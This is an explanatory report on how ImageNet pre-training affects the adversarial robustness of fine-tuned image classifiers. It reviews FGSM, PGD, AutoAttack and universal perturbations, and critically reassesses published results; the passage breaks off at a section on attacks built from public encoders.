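# What determines how far a pre-trained vision model's feature preferences carry over to adversarial robustness after fine-tuning

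## What is a feature preference, and how is downstream robustness measured?

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "beagle". Most people who need one start with a pre-trained model, also called a backbone, which is a neural network already trained on a large source dataset. For years the usual source has been ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Users then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller target dataset for their own task, such as a few thousand photographs of pets.

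The fine-tuned model usually labels ordinary photographs better than a from-scratch model, which starts from random weights and sees only the target dataset. But it can also inherit faults from the pre-trained model. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) describes the risk that an attacker downloads a public backbone and uses it to craft images that mislead any classifier built on it, even after fine-tuning.

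Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) studied this inheritance directly in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*. They split the network into a feature extractor f and a classifier g. The extractor turns an image x into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the image (512 numbers in ResNet-18, the small network they used for most of their results). The classifier, which is the last layer, turns the embedding into a label, so the whole prediction is g(f(x)). The target task has its own labels, so it needs a new g. Linear probing freezes f and trains only g, while full fine-tuning updates both, usually with a smaller learning rate for f.

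### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a classifier gets it wrong. If y is the true label and δ is the alteration, then x + δ is adversarial when

g(f(x + δ)) ≠ y and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Under the second condition, no colour value can change by more than ε. Zhang and colleagues measure the size of δ with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value, though other measures exist, such as straight-line distance (ℓ2).

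Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, and papers tend to quote ε as a fraction of that range. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives 8/255 as the standard budget on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues state their main budget as ε = 0.5 with no unit, which almost certainly means half a level out of 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 would let an attacker turn every image plain grey, and no classifier could keep the accuracies they report. Their budget is therefore a sixteenth of the CIFAR-10 standard, which matters when comparing their results with others.

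Random noise as small as an adversarial perturbation has almost no effect on a model's prediction. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) explains that the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, is far from any given image in most directions but very close in a few. An attack searches for one of those few directions. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how small changes to many inputs add up. If a model computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, then shifting every input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum increases it by ε·m·n. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, shifting each by one level (1/255) is invisible to a person but moves the sum by about 590 times the average weight.

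Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies this idea to a neural network in a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss L (the training penalty for a wrong answer) with respect to the image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every colour value by ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL).

A single step is crude because the gradient changes when the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time. If a step moves the image outside the allowed range, PGD replaces it with the nearest allowed image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients. The number in a label such as PGD-10 is the number of steps.

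That argument was too optimistic about PGD as people actually ran it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two ways it fails. A fixed step size can leave the search stuck at a mediocre point. And when a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients and queries the model repeatedly. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and for 13 of them the accuracy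 under attack was more than ten percentage points lower than the original papers had reported. AutoAttack is now the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference leaderboard, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

The choice of attack also matters in fine-tuning studies. Zhang and colleagues trained a model from scratch on a dataset of flower photographs. At ε = 0.5, it classifies 55.96% of the test images correctly under PGD-10 but only 3.48% under AutoAttack. Even at ε = 2.0, it still classifies 39.31% correctly under PGD-10. Every alteration allowed at 0.5 is also allowed at 2.0, so PGD-10 was missing adversarial examples. Switching attacks also changes which model ranks as more robust. At ε = 0.5, the fine-tuned flower model scores 27.86% under PGD-10, about half the from-scratch figure, but 11.35% under AutoAttack, about three times the from-scratch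 figure.

FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack compute a separate δ for each image, whereas a universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that fools a network on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns by going through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current pattern failed to fool the network on an image, they added the smallest change that would, then trimmed the total back to the permitted size. With a cap of 10 levels out of 255, the patterns changed the predicted label on 78% to 94% of unseen ImageNet images, depending on the network. A targeted universal perturbation pushes nearly every image towards one chosen class. Because the pattern does not depend on any particular image, it gives a rough picture of the features the network associates with that class.

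### Robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that many such alterations exist because they exploit real regularities in the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. We call this function φ to distinguish it from the extractor f, and rescale it to have average 0 and variance 1. In a task with two classes, the label y is either +1 or −1.

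- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if E[y·φ(x)] ≥ ρ. On average over the data, it points towards the correct class.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if E[min over allowed δ of y·φ(x + δ)] ≥ γ. It still points the right way on average after an attacker has done the worst possible thing to each image.
- A useful feature is non-robust if it is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. Its worst-case average is below zero, so the attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

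Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on which alterations count as allowed. A pattern can be robust at 1/255 and non-robust at 8/255.

An example adapted from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this. Each "image" consists of one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature equals the label y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Each weak feature equals 0.03·y plus random noise with standard deviation 1, so on its own it predicts the class correctly only 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features reduces the noise to 0.01 but leaves the signal at 0.03, so the average alone predicts the class correctly 99.9% of the time.

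Suppose an attacker shifts every feature by up to ε = 0.06 against the true class. The strong feature's average agreement with the label drops only from 0.90 to 0.84, while each weak feature's drops from +0.03 to −0.03. By the definitions above, the strong feature is robust and the weak ones are non-robust.

Consider two linear classifiers on this data. Both answer +1 when their score is positive and −1 otherwise.

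| Score | Typical image with y = +1 | Same image after the attack | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.005 × strong + average of weak | +0.035 | −0.025 | 99.95% | 0.5% |
| B: strong + average of weak | +1.03 | +0.91 | 95% | 95% |

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images, and adversarial accuracy is accuracy under a stated attack of a stated size. Classifiers A and B have the same features available and differ only in how much weight they give each one. This is a difference in feature preference, which in the rest of this report means the degree to which a trained network relies on non-robust rather than robust features. Classifier A has a strong preference for non-robust features. Carry-over is the part of a pre-trained model's preference that remains after fine-tuning.

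Ordinary training leads to A because the loss depends on how well a feature predicts the label, not on how easily someone could reverse it, and A's weights are close to the most accurate ones possible on this data. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that every classifier faces this trade-off in this setting. If a classifier's clean error rate is e, its adversarial accuracy is at most 19e, where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. A's clean error rate is about 0.05%, so its accuracy under attack can be at most about 1%. The theorem covers only this invented data, and there may well be a classifier that is both accurate and robust on real photographs.

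Real photographs contain useful non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10. They took each training image, say a dog, picked another class at random, say ship, and altered the image very slightly until a standard network classified it as a ship. Then they relabelled it "ship". To a person, the images in the new dataset look mislabelled. A fresh network trained on them still classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly, against 95.3% for training on the original data and 10% for guessing. A second version of the experiment controlled for any robust signal the alterations might have added. It gave every class one fixed wrong label, so that any robust signal pointed consistently the wrong way, and the new network still reached 43.7%.

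The result also held when Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images without pre-trained weights. Networks that had only non-robust features to learn from reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. All of these results concern supervised learning, in which the network trains on labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that the same features are much use outside it.

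### Adversarial training

The best-known way to change a network's preference is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues framed as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for all the network's weights. The inner maximum is the attack: for the current weights, find the alteration of each image that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on those altered images. In practice the two alternate, with a few steps of PGD on each batch of images and then one update of the weights. In the toy example this procedure produces something like B, because under attack the weak features now raise the loss. The extra attack steps make training several times slower, and accuracy on clean images usually suffers. In the experiments of Mouton and colleagues, adversarial training cut clean accuracy on the tissue slides from 88.6%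 to 76.1%. Across their five datasets it raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from practically zero to between 57% and 74%.

### Turning robustness into a number

Reporting clean accuracy next to adversarial accuracy is the standard practice, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes. Comparing a fine-tuned model with a from-scratch one is awkward on that basis, because the two often start from very different clean accuracies. A model that gets 60% of clean images right has at most 60% to lose. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the decline ratio:

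decline ratio = (clean accuracy − adversarial accuracy) / clean accuracy.

Roughly, it is the share of correct answers that the attack destroys, and a higher value means a less robust model.

Adversarial accuracy and decline ratio can rank models differently. Suppose one model has 90% clean and 45% adversarial accuracy, and another has 60% and 40%. The first has higher adversarial accuracy, but it loses half its correct answers under attack, a decline ratio of 50%, while the second loses a third. Zhang and colleagues' results on NICO, a dataset of animals and vehicles in varied surroundings, follow a similar pattern. With adversarial training only during pre-training, the fine-tuned model scores 92.31% clean and 83.93% under attack. With adversarial training during both pre-training and fine-tuning, it scores 82.61% and 76.68%. The first recipe gives adversarial accuracy about seven points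 higher, but the second has the lower decline ratio, 7.2% compared with 9.1%.

Zhang and colleagues call the decline ratio the more balanced indicator. That seems right for studying what a model relies on, but wrong for choosing a model to deploy, where what matters is how many images it will classify correctly under attack. A useless classifier that gives the same answer to every image has a decline ratio of exactly zero, so the ratio needs to be read alongside clean and adversarial accuracy. A weak attack can also make the ratio misleadingly low. The from-scratch flower model, with a clean accuracy of 61.29%, has a decline ratio of 8.7% under PGD-10 and 94% under AutoAttack.

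A deeper problem with inferring preferences from any of these numbers is that an attack can succeed for other reasons. In the toy example, the weights show the preference directly, but in a deep network it has to be inferred from how the network behaves under attack. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separate adversarial examples that manipulate non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights. To tell them apart, they train four more copies of the network from different random starting points. If an alteration also shifts the copies' predictions, it has probably changed something predictive in the image, and if it hardly affects them, they count it as a bug.

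On CIFAR-10, they found that a sizable share of the successful attacks on standard networks at small ε were bugs, and that non-robust features became the main cause as ε grew. An ε of 0.5/255 is very small, so a high decline ratio at that budget shows that a network is fragile but is weaker evidence about which features it prefers. A claim that pre-training passes on non-robust features needs a more direct test.

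## Are fine-tuned models easier to fool than models trained from scratch?

Zhang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models trained from scratch by training both on the same target data and attacking them in the same way, in a study first posted in 2021 and published at the AAAI conference in 2023. They made three versions of ResNet-18 for each target dataset. One started from random weights, one was a linear probe on frozen ImageNet features, and one was fully fine-tuned from ImageNet weights.

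Five of the seven target datasets contain ordinary photographs: Pets (37 breeds of cat and dog), Flowers (102 species), Cars (196 models), Food (101 dishes) and NICO. The other two are CIFAR10 and Alphabet, a synthetic set of letters.

The main test was PGD-10 at ε = 0.5, which is half of one colour level out of 255 if the previous section's reading of the unit is right. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so saving the altered picture would erase or distort most of these changes. The test therefore measures how sensitive a network is, but provides little evidence of what an attacker could do by uploading a photograph.

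These are the results for Pets and CIFAR10:

| Target dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-10 | Decline ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | From scratch | 60.62% | 40.23% | 33.6% |
| Pets | Fully fine-tuned | 89.78% | 15.70% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR10 | From scratch | 95.44% | 57.33% | 39.9% |
| CIFAR10 | Fully fine-tuned | 95.54% | 1.34% | 98.6% |

The fine-tuned Pets model did much better than the one trained from scratch on clean photographs, but much worse under attack. The two models ranked the same way on the other five datasets. Linear probing did worse than full fine-tuning, presumably because a frozen feature extractor keeps any weaknesses it had from pre-training.

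The CIFAR10 rows are the easiest to interpret because 50,000 training images are enough for the from-scratch model to match the fine-tuned one on clean images. Under PGD-10, however, the two models are 56 points apart.

The Pets result is harder to interpret because the fine-tuned model classifies many more clean images correctly. Some of those extra images are probably difficult ones that it only just gets right, so an attack would change their classification most easily. That would raise the decline ratio even if the two models were equally robust on the easy images, but it can't explain the whole gap. Even if the fine-tuned model lost all 29 extra points of accuracy to the attack, it would still have lost 74% of the remaining 60.62%, against 34% for the from-scratch model.

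### The same models under AutoAttack

All of this depends on PGD-10 finding adversarial examples reliably, and the results for the flower models already showed that it can miss many of them. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues ran FGSM, the single-step attack, and on Pets, Cars and Flowers it left the from-scratch models with slightly lower accuracy than PGD-10 did, which also suggests that PGD-10 missed some adversarial examples.

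FGSM shouldn't fool the model more often than PGD-10 if PGD is working properly. Both attacks search the same set of allowed images, but PGD-10 calculates the gradient ten times and FGSM only once. So if FGSM succeeds more often, PGD-10 is missing adversarial examples that a single step can reach, and its accuracy figure can't be the worst case. The margin between the two attacks was small, but it implies that the nine extra gradient calculations didn't make the attack any stronger.

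Both weaknesses that Croce and Hein found in PGD may have contributed here. PGD takes small steps of a fixed size, which partly cancel if the sign of the gradient keeps flipping, whereas FGSM uses its whole perturbation budget in one step.

The other weakness, overconfidence, is easiest to see in a formula. Take a model with two classes, and let m be its score for the right class minus its score for the wrong one. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient with respect to the image is

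∇ₓL = −(1 − p)·∇ₓm,

where p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) is the probability the model gives to the right class. When m is 20, the factor 1 − p is about two billionths, and 32-bit arithmetic starts to lose numbers that small when it adds them to numbers near 1. Which of the two problems affected these particular models is unclear, and it could be both.

AutoAttack guards against both, and on Pets and Flowers it changed the results a great deal:

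| Target dataset | Model | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | AutoAttack figure as a share of PGD-10 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | From scratch | 40.23% | 5.61% | 14% |
| Pets | Fully fine-tuned | 15.70% | 1.04% | 7% |
| Flowers | From scratch | 55.96% | 3.48% | 6% |
| Flowers | Fully fine-tuned | 27.86% | 11.35% | 41% |

A stronger attack always lowers accuracy somewhat, but usually by much less than the 52 points the from-scratch flower model lost. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports a more typical drop of about two and a half points. Its model, trained with a penalty on the size of its gradients, kept 54% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255 and 51.58% under AutoAttack. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because the 2024 paper's PGD attack used ten times as many steps and its model had been trained for robustness. Still, a 52-point drop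 means that the flower model's PGD-10 accuracy mostly reflected the weakness of that attack rather than the model's robustness.

On Pets, the fine-tuned model is still less robust. The decline ratios are now 90.7% for the model trained from scratch and 98.8% for the fine-tuned model, up from 34% and 83% under PGD-10. Under attack, the from-scratch model classifies 56 of every thousand test photographs correctly, and the fine-tuned model about 10. The official test set has 3,669 photographs, so chance in the selection of test images doesn't explain the difference. But the difference seems to matter little in practice, because both models are close to useless under attack and the fine-tuned model gets 292 more photographs right per thousand on clean images.

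On Flowers, the order reverses, and the fine-tuned model is more robust on both measures. Its decline ratio would be only 88.7% even if it had classified every clean image correctly, compared with 94.3% for the from-scratch model. This contradicts the paper's statement that fine-tuned models are worse on every criterion. A second, much weaker exception occurs on Food under FGSM at ε = 2.0, where the fine-tuned model scored 4.97% and the from-scratch model 4.29%.

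Under AutoAttack, the original gap in robustness between fine-tuned and from-scratch models remains large on CIFAR10 and Alphabet, but it is small on most of the natural-image datasets and reversed on Flowers. ImageNet pre-training therefore made ResNet-18 clearly easier to fool on two of the seven datasets, neither of which looks much like ImageNet's large photographs. The claim that pre-training makes models easier to fool in general rests mainly on an attack that was failing against the from-scratch models.

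That doesn't prove the two kinds of model are equally robust on photographs. When an attack fools both on nearly every image, as AutoAttack does on Pets, their accuracies can't differ much. Testing with a smaller ε might reveal a difference again, as might measuring the smallest change that flips each image's predicted label. The PGD-10 results can't replace either test, because they overstated the from-scratch models' robustness by an unknown amount on each dataset.

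### An earlier study found the opposite

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2020), by a different group whose first author is also called Zhang, had made the same comparison a year earlier. It found that fine-tuned models were more robust than models trained from scratch to FGSM attacks made directly on each model.

Five transfer tasks used images of 32 by 32 pixels. Four involved reading digits, with sources and targets drawn from handwriting (MNIST and USPS), house numbers (SVHN) and synthetic digits. The fifth moved from CIFAR10 to STL10, both sets of everyday photographs. The target datasets had only 74 to 4,800 labelled images. The fine-tuned model was more accurate under attack in all five tasks, and its lead grew with the size of the perturbation. In one task, a model pre-trained on 604,000 house numbers was fine-tuned on 600 MNIST digits. At the largest perturbation,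 its accuracy was 84.96%, compared with 50.86% for the model trained from scratch.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because their methods differ in many ways. Yinghua Zhang and colleagues scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1, so their largest perturbation budget of 0.125 is about 16 colour levels, around 32 times the main budget in the ResNet-18 study. They also used only FGSM, the weakest of the standard attacks, and most of their networks had five layers.

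The amount of target data may matter more than any of these. With only 50 MNIST training images, the from-scratch model scored 91.59% on clean images and 71.45% under attack at half the largest budget, a relative drop of roughly 22%. The fine-tuned model scored about 96.6% and 85.5%, a drop of roughly 11%. With more labelled images, the from-scratch model improved while the fine-tuned model stayed about the same. Part of fine-tuning's apparent advantage could therefore come from comparing it with a model that has seen too little data.

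This might also explain the reversal on Flowers. The official split of that dataset has at most 20 training photographs per species, against about 100 per breed in Pets and 5,000 per class in CIFAR10. Under AutoAttack, the from-scratch model loses to the fine-tuned one on Flowers but wins easily on CIFAR10. The three datasets differ in many other ways, though, so this explanation is only a guess. A better test would be to shrink one dataset in stages, train both kinds of model at each size and run AutoAttack on all of them.

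Yinghua Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, that fine-tuning makes the loss smoother. They measured the gradient of the loss with respect to each image and found that it tended to be smaller in the fine-tuned models. For one small FGSM step, the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values, so a smaller gradient means less damage from that step. But because of the factor 1 − p in the formula above, a model that is merely more confident also has smaller gradients, even if its decision boundary is no further away. Fine-tuned models with higher clean accuracy may well be more confident, and FGSM results don't distinguish greater confidence from a more distant boundary.

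### Attackers who hold the source model

The second half of the same study points to the opposite conclusion. Here the attacker cannot see the target model or even its outputs, so they craft adversarial examples on the source model and then try them on the target.

The difference was clearest when the source model had learned MNIST digits and the target task was USPS digits. At the largest perturbation budget, a USPS model trained from scratch kept more than 80% accuracy against adversarial examples made using the source model, while a USPS model fine-tuned from the source model kept 17.53%. When the source and target models had instead both started from the same SVHN model, the target model kept 70.59%. Sharing a starting model therefore also made the target easier to fool, though much less than fine-tuning it directly from the source did.

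To compare borrowed and direct attacks, Yinghua Zhang and colleagues defined a transferability score,

γ = (a_b − a_w) / a_w,

where a_b is the accuracy under borrowed examples and a_w is the accuracy under a direct FGSM attack. The score is usually positive, because an attacker who can see the model should do more damage. The 2024 study of input gradients shows the normal order: its model kept 63.59% against PGD examples borrowed from another network and 54% against PGD examples made on the model itself.

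For the fine-tuned USPS model, γ fell below zero, meaning the borrowed attack did more damage than the direct one. This is the same kind of warning as FGSM beating PGD-10, since an attacker with full access could have used the borrowed examples too. The direct FGSM score must therefore overstate the model's robustness, and its real accuracy at that budget is at most 17.53%, based on the study's figures. A failing attack made this fine-tuned model look more robust than it was, as happened with the from-scratch models in the ResNet-18 study.

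A low accuracy under attack is more trustworthy than a high one, because the attacker has found examples that fool the model, whereas a high accuracy may only mean that the search failed. The 17.53% here, the 1.34% on CIFAR10 and the low AutoAttack scores on Pets and Flowers are therefore reliable for both kinds of model, but the 40.23% and 55.96% that the from-scratch models scored under PGD-10 were unreliable.

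The borrowed attack is simplest when the source and target tasks have the same labels, as with two sets of digits. An attacker who has only an ImageNet classifier can't directly use it to make an image that looks like the wrong digit. For STL10, Yinghua Zhang and colleagues got around this by first fine-tuning the ImageNet model on CIFAR10, which has nearly the same classes, and using the result to craft the attack. Oddly, when they used a model trained on MNIST as the common starting point for house numbers and synthetic digits, transferability was lower than for models trained from scratch. They suspect that plain handwritten digits are too unlike the other two datasets.

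*Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* made a second comparison of this type with a larger network, the standard image classifier Inception V3, on photographs of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. The attack used universal perturbations computed from natural images, so an attacker would not need access to patients' data. These perturbations were less effective against models trained from scratch than against models pre-trained on ImageNet. On skin lesions, a perturbation computed from ImageNet photographs fooled the from-scratch model only about half the time, even at twice the size used in the main experiment.

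Models trained from scratch and transferred models have nearly the same clean accuracy on the retinal scans (95.3% and 95.5%) and the X-rays (97.8% and 97.6%), so differences in clean accuracy don't complicate those comparisons as they do with Pets. On skin lesions, the from-scratch model was less accurate, at 79.2% against 87.7%. The experiment shows that ImageNet pre-training makes models vulnerable to one particular attack, but not that from-scratch medical models would resist attacks designed for them.

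Whether fine-tuned models are easier to fool depends partly on the attacker. Standard training gives little protection on most photographic datasets against a strong attack by someone who can see the whole model, whichever weights it starts from. But if the attacker has only the public backbone or a close relative of it, training from scratch seems to offer a real advantage, because the attacker then has no near-copy of the model to develop attacks on.

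### Recent work mostly leaves out the comparison

A replication with modern attacks and a control model trained from scratch would be valuable, but studies from 2025 and 2026 have tended to address other questions. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) tracks how robustness changes as a pre-trained model adapts to a new dataset. It assumes that the model inherited its initial robustness from pre-training, which is reasonable for its purpose but leaves open whether a model trained from scratch would have been more or less robust.

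*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares a range of ResNet-based backbones and finds that the ones most vulnerable on ImageNet also tend to be the most vulnerable after linear probing on other datasets. This is good evidence that the choice of backbone matters when the backbone stays frozen. But it doesn't show whether pre-trained models are easier to fool than models trained from scratch, because a strong correlation among pre-trained models could hold even if all of them were more robust than a from-scratch model, or all less robust.

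The most recent study, *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026), is also the least informative. John and Behmanush fine-tuned three ImageNet models (ResNet50, DenseNet121 and MobileNet-V2) on CIFAR10, CIFAR100, MNIST and SVHN for up to 60 epochs. They attacked the fine-tuned models with FGSM, PGD and random noise, using ε from 0.001 to 0.5, and reported the lowest and highest accuracy for each combination. They trained no model from scratch, so even flawless measurements could only compare fine-tuned models with each other.

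The measurements also have problems. ResNet50 classifies 92.44% of clean CIFAR10 images correctly, but its accuracy under random noise is at most 51.15% at any noise size. At ε = 0.001, the noise is around a quarter of a colour level or less, which should have almost no effect on any working classifier. Something other than the noise must have caused the 41-point drop. The code may have prepared the images differently for the clean test and the attacks, but this is only a guess.

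Other results also look suspect. DenseNet121 has the same lowest and highest scores under random noise as under FGSM on both CIFAR100 and SVHN, to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error. On MNIST, MobileNet-V2's lowest accuracy is 10.22% under FGSM but 69.62% under PGD. FGSM, the single-step attack, also lowered accuracy more than PGD in the ResNet-18 study, but only slightly, while here the gap is 59 points.

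John and Behmanush conclude that robustness varies with the dataset and that people should choose a model to suit their own data. They are probably right, but these numbers don't establish it. Their clean accuracies are more usable. ResNet50 had the highest on three of the four datasets and trailed DenseNet121 by 0.16 points on MNIST.

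## What shows that the weakness comes from the pre-trained model?

A fine-tuned model's weakness could come from pre-trained weights that already respond to non-robust features, or from non-robust features in the fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues ran four tests to find out which. They compared the models' internal representations, looked at the patterns that fool each model, and checked how early in training those patterns work. Finally, they made a pattern using only the pre-trained model and tried it on the other models.

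### Similar representations

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures how alike two networks' representations are. Both networks process the same images, and the analyst records how strongly each neuron responds to each image. CCA then looks for a weighted sum of the first network's neurons and a weighted sum of the second network's neurons that rise and fall together as closely as possible. If a and b list the values of the two sums, one per image and shifted to average zero, their correlation is

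ρ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

CCA then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and repeats until no pairs remain. The similarity score is the average of all the correlations, which Zhang and colleagues rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

By this score, the fine-tuned model was closer to the pre-trained model than to the from-scratch one on most of the seven datasets, both in an early block of the feature extractor and across all four blocks. The fine-tuned and from-scratch models were more alike in the early block than across all four, which makes sense if early layers detect edges and simple textures that most image tasks need.

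So fine-tuning leaves much of the pre-trained network in place. That isn't very surprising, since the fine-tuned model starts as a copy of the pre-trained one and its feature extractor usually gets a smaller learning rate. The comparison also lacks a second model trained from scratch. Two networks trained on the same data from different random weights end up with somewhat different representations, so a second model would have shown how much of the gap comes from the starting weights.

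The bigger problem is that two networks can have similar representations without sharing weaknesses. A robust backbone would presumably also resemble the models fine-tuned from it. CCA also ignores scale. If one network multiplies a neuron's output by 100, the score stays the same, even though a tiny change to the image now moves that output 100 times as far. Two networks could therefore get a perfect score and still differ a lot in how sensitive they are to small changes in the image.

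### What the fooling patterns look like

The next test used targeted universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that push the model's prediction for nearly every image towards one chosen class. Zhang and colleagues noticed that these patterns also work without an underlying image. The fine-tuned Alphabet model classifies the pattern for the letter A, on its own, as "A" with 100.00% confidence. They therefore treated each pattern as a picture of the features the model associates with that letter.

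The fine-tuned model's patterns look like noise, while the from-scratch model's patterns contain visible strokes of the target letter. Pictures made from the models' gradients show the same contrast. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuned model prefers non-robust features and that the from-scratch model relies on letter shapes. This is consistent with the models' accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.5, where the from-scratch Alphabet model still classifies 99.69% of images correctly and the fine-tuned one gets none right.

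Alphabet is an unusually easy case, though, with simple synthetic shapes and 1,000 training images per letter. On photographs, a recognisable pattern is not a reliable sign of robustness. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) computed targeted patterns for standard ResNet-18 models trained on ten groups of ImageNet classes. The patterns contained recognisable bird heads, dog heads and car outlines, even though ordinary, noise-like perturbations fooled the same models.

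Park and colleagues also measured how much useful signal these patterns carry by repeating the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. A new network trained on images linked to their labels only by ordinary perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy on normal test images. With universal perturbations, accuracy was only 23.2%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Universal perturbations therefore contain some non-robust features, but only a small part of those a model can use. The from-scratch model could also rely on non-robust features that don't appear in its letter-shaped patterns.

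Even if the pictures were a complete guide to each model's preferences, they wouldn't show where those preferences came from.

### When the patterns start to work

To find out where the weakness comes from, Zhang and colleagues took the universal perturbation made for the fully fine-tuned Alphabet model, applied it to the same model at earlier points in fine-tuning, and counted how often the model gave the target letter. The success rate was already very high in the first training batches.

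A few batches of fine-tuning leave little time to learn new features from the letters, so the feature extractor probably learned to respond to the pattern during pre-training. But the ImageNet model has no class for the letter A, and the new classifier starts from random weights, so it has to learn from the target data to associate this response with "A".

The test can't rule out that fine-tuning also strengthens the feature, because if nearly every attack succeeds from the start, the success rate can hardly rise. Repeating the test with a smaller perturbation, and on photographs rather than letters, would be useful.

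### A pattern made on the pre-trained model alone

The strongest of the four tests used universal perturbations made with the pre-trained ImageNet model. Zhang and colleagues added the perturbations to images from the other target datasets and measured the decline ratio of the fine-tuned and from-scratch models. The fine-tuned models lost a clear share of their accuracy, while the from-scratch models lost very little.

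The perturbation was made using only the pre-trained model, so fine-tuning can't have shaped it. The models trained from scratch serve as a control, because a perturbation that simply damaged images would have harmed them too. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned model shares weaknesses with the pre-trained model.

It is less certain that those weaknesses are non-robust features. Some adversarial examples exploit bugs in one particular set of weights rather than features of the data, and copying the weights copies the bugs. A model trained from scratch would inherit neither the bugs nor the features, so its resistance doesn't show which of them the fine-tuned model inherited. Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations transfer less well than ordinary ones between independently trained networks, so some of the from-scratch models' resistance would be expected of any unrelated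 network. A better control would be a second ImageNet model trained from different random weights. If perturbations computed on that model also harmed the fine-tuned model, the cause would more likely be something both models learned from ImageNet.

*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on encoders, which are feature extractors without a final classifier. The encoders were trained on CIFAR10 with self-supervised methods, most of which use unlabelled images. Perturbations developed on an encoder trained with SimCLR pushed over 98% of images into the chosen class on four of the eight other encoders, but only 19.59% on another. Success on separately trained encoders is hard to explain by the quirks of one set of weights, so at least some of the weakness probably comes from features that several methods learn from the same data.

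The ImageNet test also gives only a minimum for how much of the total weakness is inherited. Suppose a fine-tuned model classifies 90% of clean images correctly, 60% with the backbone's universal perturbation added, and 1% under a full attack. If the universal perturbation doesn't harm a from-scratch model, about 30 of the 89 percentage points lost under the full attack come from a shared weakness. The other 59 could come from new weaknesses or from inherited ones that need a different perturbation for each image.

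Swapping the pre-trained model while keeping the fine-tuning method the same tests cause more directly. Zhang and colleagues replaced the standard backbone with an adversarially trained one and gave both models standard fine-tuning on the same data. With the swap, the fine-tuned NICO model's accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 28.33% to 83.93%. PGD-10 is an imperfect attack, but if the weakness came entirely from the target data, the swap should have made little difference.

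### Do perturbations made on a public encoder survive fine-tuning?

Security researchers have also studied how models inherit weaknesses from a pre-trained encoder. They assume that the attacker can download the encoder but can't see the model built from it.

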